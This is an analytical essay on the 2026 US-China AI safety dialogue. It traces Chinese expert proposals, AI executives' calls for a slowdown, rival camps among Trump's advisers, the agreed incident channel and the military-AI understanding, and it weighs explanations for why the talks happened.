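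Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, argued that the race narrative increased mistrust and gave developers incentives that conflict with safety. She also warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A sweeping agreement seemed unrealistic to her, so she proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on testing models, crisis simulations and a way to communicate about incidents.

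Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed procedures. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, also favoured incident reporting and exchanges on testing, but said China would not accept risk rules that the United States had written alone. She warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian models, open-source software or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to have a say.

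An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. The model that worried Bessent had therefore also come up in China's policy debate by the week of the summit.

### The companies' call to slow down

On 11 September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could cooperate on safety. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI later that day, and Elon Musk also backed the idea. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had already signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace AI development.

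The request for a waiver addresses a real obstacle to slowing down. A company that delays a model by six months loses customers to the others, so each would like the rest to slow down first. They could solve this by agreeing on a common delay, but such an agreement may break antitrust law. The request may have been motivated both by this problem and by commercial advantage, since a waiver could let the largest companies agree on terms that smaller rivals had no part in writing.

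Trump replied two days later at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States led China, he wanted to keep it that way, and "whoever wins with AI wins". He acknowledged that the government could introduce guardrails, but complained of "negative forces" who were raising things that would not happen.

For years AI companies had told the government that safety rules would let China take the lead. When the heads of three leading American developers asked for a slowdown, the president used the same argument against them. He evidently didn't need them to keep making it, though other business leaders still opposed regulation and some could reach him directly.

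### The contest among Trump's advisers

On 16 September the *Wall Street Journal* described a struggle inside the White House over what Trump should do about AI. Senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). A summary of the report by the Taiwanese site NOWnews (2026) describes two camps among Trump's aides, one of which wanted stronger regulation. According to its headline, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had worked to block that regulation.

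*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, an Axios article (Curi, 2026), reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. It describes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. According to Curi's sources, the Commerce Department had by then reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

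A friend or donor who telephones the president can bypass the layers of staff that a think tank has to persuade. The call can also leave no record, whereas staff write memos that historians may eventually read. This method is fast, but its results may not last, because somebody else can call the next day. Policy made this way is likely to change direction often, as it did over the oversight order in May and June.

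Both camps had access, so access alone can't explain Trump's decisions. In September he gave each camp something. He refused to support a slowdown at home, as Sacks and Michael would have wanted, and approved the talks with China that Bessent was preparing. He may have treated the two proposals differently because talks don't delay anyone's model, so a president who cared mainly about staying ahead could accept them while giving up very little.

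### What the two governments agreed in September

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this contrasted even with Xi's position.

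Both governments published the outcome. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists eight points. In the seventh, the governments agree to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence".

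The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls the technology AI. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". American government documents now use it for AI in general, not only for the systems that Aschenbrenner and others had in mind. A distinctive word in an official text is often a sign that officials have adopted an expert idea, but in this case they adopted only the word, which may cause problems later. For example, under the White House's definition, the Future of Life Institute's proposal to prohibit superintelligence would apply to an ordinary chatbot.

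Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness could depend on these details. Suppose an AI agent in China begins to damage an American power company's computers, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If China would report a real accident 80 per cent of the time and falsely report one after an attack 10 per cent of the time, a Chinese report of an accident raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 89 per cent. If China would make a false report after an attack 40 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 67 per cent.

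Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence. With the first set of numbers, the probability of an accident falls to 18 per cent if Beijing doesn't call. But Chinese officials might have stayed silent only because they thought the damage too small to report, and the Americans would then be more suspicious than if there had been no channel. Xiao's warning about mistaking malfunctions for attacks is therefore a reason both to have a channel and to agree in advance on when to use it.

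The summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The leaders had already agreed to the dialogue in May, so the main addition was the incident channel.

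Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The next week Trump met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Accounts differ on who would share the job. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while Curi names as co-chair Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran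 who heads the government's personnel office. The trade commission's role could matter because the commission enforces antitrust law, and Amodei had asked for a waiver from that law.

Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor told Curi that the group's instructions were to avoid holding up innovation and keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward. He expected to begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and expected Clayton to stay close to the intelligence agencies.

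The group has 120 days. If that period began on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027, after the new Congress takes office. Kupor opposed writing fixed rules into law because he thought the technology would soon make them obsolete, and he suggested that agencies might each regulate AI in their own field. He and other officials preferred outside audits and reports to company boards, which they thought could be nearly as powerful as government oversight because of securities law. A company whose auditors had warned the board of a serious danger would risk lawsuits if it misled investors about it. Clayton knows this area of law well, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. But securities law mainly protects people who buy shares, and offers much less to a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

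The task force could become the kind of institution that Haas thought gives expert advice a lasting effect. Before that, AI policy in the White House depended heavily on one person. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the former chief of staff and the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. The White House was trying to fill the gap left by staff changes. An adviser's influence can end when the adviser leaves, but a task force can at least produce a report and some staff who know the subject. Kupor told Curi that nobody disagreed with the president on the main point, that "we need to win", but the task force may still split along the same lines as the officials around it.

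### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which should include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. A reprint of the article, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), has him describing the purpose as guarding against shared risks and avoiding "a misunderstanding between our two systems". This agenda was broader than keeping models from non-state actors, and closer to what Xiao and Cai had proposed in May.

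Trump met Xi on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements.

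Bessent described that agreement in two ways in the same interview, which Reuters summarised in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A general who orders an attack and then lets drones choose all the targets would break the first version but comply with the second. Either version would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government can easily check how the other's army uses its software, and until the wording is settled they have no clear standard to check it against.

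BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent mentioned "other safeguards", so the claim may have some basis. But he talked mostly about the military deal, even though he had good reason to advertise a broader one.

Trump's own remarks in November were harder to reconcile. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on the day he met Xi, he told the assembled leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his opposition to global rules with Xi's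 call for coordination. The remarks are consistent if Trump accepts voluntary measures and private understandings with Xi but rejects anything that could bind American companies. His advisers can also cite different parts of the remarks to support different policies.

Competition continued alongside the talks. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips the same week. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He insisted that the agreement on military AI was unrelated to this competition. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

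### Why did the talks happen?

The official texts show what the governments were willing to announce, and Kupor and Bessent spoke on the record. Most of what is known about the struggle among Trump's advisers comes from anonymous sources. They were probably close to the events, and reporters usually check such accounts with more than one person, so the existence of two camps is fairly certain. The sources are much less reliable on who changed Trump's mind, because an official who wants to look influential has a reason to credit a meeting he attended. Chinese decision-making is even harder to see, because foreign ministry statements and essays by academics don't show what Xi's advisers told him, or whether he agreed to the dialogue because he feared AI or because he gave up little by doing so.

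Demonstrated capability is the simplest explanation for the dialogue, but it explains why cyberattacks and incidents were on the agenda better than why there was an agenda at all. After Mythos, officials no longer needed forecasts or essays to believe that AI could threaten banks, and people in China were debating the model too. Similar evidence helped in earlier cases, as when the MAUD report convinced Conant that a bomb was possible. But Zhao and Fu had asked for talks before anybody outside Anthropic knew much about Mythos. People also drew different conclusions from the same technology. Amodei and Altman concluded that they should slow down, while Trump said that the dangers would not happen.

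Track 2 preparation can be tested by comparing what the Chinese experts proposed in May with what followed.

| Proposal in May | Who made it | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Agreed in September, with no definition of an incident |
| Exchanges on how to test models | Xiao, Cai | Bessent expected them as part of the dialogue |
| Exercises based on imagined crises | Xiao | Absent from China's September list |
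| Build on the nuclear understanding | Sun | Extended to other military decisions, by Bessent's account |
| Include other countries | Sun, Cai | Washington rejects global governance of AI |

The match is good for the first two proposals and partial for the fourth. But a hotline is the first thing most people would suggest for two nuclear powers, and some people compared this one to the Cold War's "red telephone". Bessent's staff could have thought of it without reading anything from Tsinghua. The proposals were also public, so the match is little evidence of what the April travellers achieved. Unofficial experts probably influenced the content of the talks more than the decision to hold them, as in the American-Soviet meetings of the 1960s. The pattern in the table supports that reading, since both governments took up only the less demanding proposals.

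Public opinion before the midterms is the weakest explanation for the talks, though it may explain the task force. Curi describes Americans as increasingly anxious about AI safety, and Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported in early October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. A task force that consults churches and consumer groups a month before an election looks like a response to voters. But Trump agreed to the dialogue in May, and in September he publicly dismissed the fears worried voters would have wanted him to take seriously. The agreement on military AI came after the election, too late to help in the campaign.

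Trade bargaining explains the timing much better. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, mostly to discuss tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. In September they extended their trade truce and agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Presidents like to announce results, and an AI dialogue is easier to grant than a lower tariff. But there is no good evidence that either side made a trade concession in exchange for the dialogue. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, so the United States does not seem to have traded better chips for safety talks.

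Bessent connects most of these explanations. He had worried about what Mythos could do to banks, he had access to Trump, and he handled trade with China, which gave him regular meetings where he could raise AI. In Kingdon's terms, he joined the streams. With a different treasury secretary, Trump and Xi might still have promised in May to talk about AI, since the Chinese side was willing and the promise required little of either side. An incident channel by September seems less likely, because no other senior American official appears to have pushed for one as hard.

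If the dialogue was mainly a by-product of trade diplomacy, it should fade when trade relations worsen. The trade truce expires in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance, and the presidents may decide in Miami whether to renew it. If both governments kept an incident channel open through a new tariff war, that would be much better evidence that they believe in the shared danger than anything they have announced so far.
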